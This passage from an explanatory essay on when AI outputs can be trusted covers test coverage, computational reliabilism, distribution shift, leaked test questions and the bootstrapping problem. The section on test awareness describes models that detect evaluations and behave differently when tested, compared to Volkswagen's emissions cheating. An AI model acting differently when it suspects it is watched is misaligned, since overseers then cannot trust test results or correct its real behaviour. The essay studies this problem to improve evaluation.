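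Anyone who builds a test set has to choose which cases to include, and a model can do much worse on the cases left out. A set of medical exam questions in English measures how well a model answers questions of that kind, and the average can hide a low score on drug doses for patients with kidney disease. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested an image classifier that recognised vehicles such as school buses in their usual positions. When they turned the vehicles, it misclassified 97% of the possible positions, and it mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. A test set of ordinary photographs would probably not include an overturned bus, but a driverless car might encounter one.

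There is probably no single correct type. When making a decision, it is sensible to use the narrowest type that reflects the features known to affect errors and still contains enough cases to measure. If the man's doctor knows that kidney disease makes the model less accurate, she should use the 70% figure, even though it is uncertain, and look up the dose.

### Computational reliabilism

Nobody can follow every step of the computation behind the model's answer. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can still be justified in believing the results of such systems, a view they called computational reliabilism. It began as a theory about computer simulations, and Durán later extended it to machine learning (Schmidt and Blatt, *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, 2026). On this view, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable computational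 process and someone can give reasons for thinking that the process is reliable.

Durán and Formanek list four sources for those reasons. Verification and validation check whether a program does what its designers intended and whether its results match known cases. Robustness analysis tests whether the results stay the same when irrelevant details change. For example, a recommended dose shouldn't depend on the patient's spelling. The third source is the past successes and failures of the system and others like it. Finally, experts can judge whether the methods and results make sense. None of these requires a full explanation of a particular answer.

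Schmidt and Blatt object that the theory assesses the reliability of the computation alone, when it should assess the whole process, including the person who uses the result. They describe a police officer who sends a robot into a suspected bomb laboratory. The robot's screen shows "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's weaknesses looks again. Suppose also that a medical model gets 90 of 100 cases right. A specialist who corrects 8 of its 10 errors but wrongly overrules 2 right answers ends up with 96 right, while a patient who accepts every answer ends up with 90. The objection doesn't apply when no person reviews the result, as when an agent deletes files without asking anyone.

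Schmidt and Blatt also object that Durán and Formanek don't specify how reliable a process has to be. They think this depends on what is morally at stake, which fits the action threshold. They add that most users can't assess the four sources themselves and need independent organisations to certify systems for them. Certifiers have more time and skill than users, but they still have to choose what to test.

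A system can also have an excellent record and be unreliable in the case at hand. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a soldier in a tank whose data feed has been accurate in the past. An enemy secretly takes over the feed and sends a fake warning that civilians are in front of the target. By chance, civilians really are walking past. The soldier's belief is true and comes from a source with a good record, but she would have received the same warning if no civilians had been there. Robert Nozick argued that a person knows something only if she wouldn't have believed it had it been false. A record of past successes can't show that this condition still holds.

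### Why test results may not carry over

Distribution shift can change a system's success rate even if the system stays the same. Suppose an assistant is right on 99% of ordinary folders and 80% of shared ones. In a test where one folder in ten is shared, it scores 97.1%. In an office where half the folders are shared, it scores 89.5%. Developers can correct for this if they know both rates and the new mix, but not for conditions they never tested. Waymo's comparison covers cities that get little snow and leaves out motorways, so its results can't show how the cars handle either.

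Results can differ even among places where the cars do operate. IIHS found that the cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but 4% more in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so chance could explain much of the difference. Conditions can also change over time. When the pandemic began in 2020, people suddenly bought face masks and hand gel, and programs that had predicted demand accurately became badly wrong.

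Leaked test questions inflate scores because a model can remember an answer that it couldn't have worked out. If 30% of a test's questions appeared in the training data with their answers, and the model would get 60% of new questions right, it could score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. In 2025 Shanchao Liang and colleagues looked for signs of this in a widely used programming test. They gave models a description of a software fault, without the code, and asked which file contained it. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time on the test's problems, but at most 53% on problems from projects outside the test. Familiarity with well-known projects could explain part of the gap, but the score would then still be a poor guide to how a model would do on an unfamiliar program.

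Test awareness can be harder to correct, because testing changes the behaviour that testers want to measure. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might learn something similar from training in artificial settings. Suppose an assistant always opens the backup drive when it suspects a test, and half the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 95% of tests and 5% of real jobs, it will open the drive in 97.5% of tests but only 52.5% of real jobs.

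Models can often tell tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to separate records of the two, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use, which makes good test results like those of Claude Mythos 5.2 hard to interpret. Developers can make tests more realistic, or compare runs in which the model says it suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. But a model can suspect a test without writing that down, and probes that read beliefs from its activations aren't yet accurate enough to show reliably whether it does.

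### Checking a source against itself

Every test needs a source for the right answers, and that source can be wrong too. In 1986 the philosopher William Alston argued that nobody can show that the senses are reliable without relying on them. A woman might list 1,000 times she saw something that was really there, but she would have learned that it was there by looking. Alston called this kind of argument epistemically circular, because she can accept the premises only if she already trusts her senses in practice. It isn't circular in the ordinary sense, since the conclusion isn't one of the premises. Memory and reasoning have the same problem, since we can check each faculty only by using that faculty or the others.

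Jonathan Vogel turned this into an objection to reliabilism in 2000. In his example, Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge, which happens to be reliable, though she has no evidence that it is. When the gauge shows "full", she believes both that it shows "full" and that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable. A reliable process produced each of her beliefs about the tank, so it seems a reliabilist must accept her conclusion, even though she has never checked the tank. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects every theory that lets a source give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable.

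The photographer's assistant could make Roxanne's mistake on a large scale. It could read "Synced" on 1,000 folders, conclude each time that a copy exists, and then check the labels against those conclusions. The labels would score 1,000 out of 1,000 even if they were all wrong.

We could require independent evidence that a source is reliable before anyone relies on it. This rules out Roxanne's argument, but the independent evidence comes from another source, whose reliability must be shown too. If the requirement applies to every source, including the senses, nobody can start relying on any of them.

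A better reliabilist reply to Vogel is that Roxanne's method of testing gauges is unreliable. It would approve every gauge, including a broken one stuck on "full", so her conclusion that her gauge is reliable isn't justified, even if her beliefs about the tank are. For the same reason, confirmation is worthless if the source couldn't have given any other result. But this reply doesn't answer Alston, because even a check that could fail has to rely on some source.

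Alston's own answer was practical. He held that it is reasonable to go on using our senses unless they give us grounds for distrust, because every alternative raises the same problem. We would have such grounds if, for example, sight and touch constantly disagreed or our predictions about what we would see kept failing. Sight has passed many tests of this kind that it might have failed. Passing them doesn't prove that sight is reliable, since the victim of an evil demon could have equally consistent experiences, but the tests would rule out a fortune-teller's crystal ball.

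Outside checks help because they don't depend on the source being checked. If the photographer plugs the backup drive into another computer and opens her pictures, the assistant's weights and notes don't affect what she sees. She still relies on her eyes, the other computer, and her memory of which pictures should be there, and though she can check each of these in turn, she can never check them all at once.

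The checker's errors also limit what a test can establish. Suppose doctors write an answer key that is right 99% of the time, and use it to test a medical model that is right 99.9% of the time. If their errors are independent, the model will appear right only about 98.9% of the time, and most of its apparent mistakes will be mistakes in the key. The doctors can find the key's mistakes by re-examining each disagreement, perhaps with a laboratory test, but this won't reveal errors that the model and the key share.

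Collisions are easier to check than medical answers, because people can notice one that a car's software missed. The Cruise taxi never detected that it was dragging a woman, but she, the police and an insurer could tell without its sensors that it had hit her. But according to IIHS, around half of all crashes go unreported, so researchers have to estimate how many unreported crashes human drivers have before they can compare them with driverless cars.
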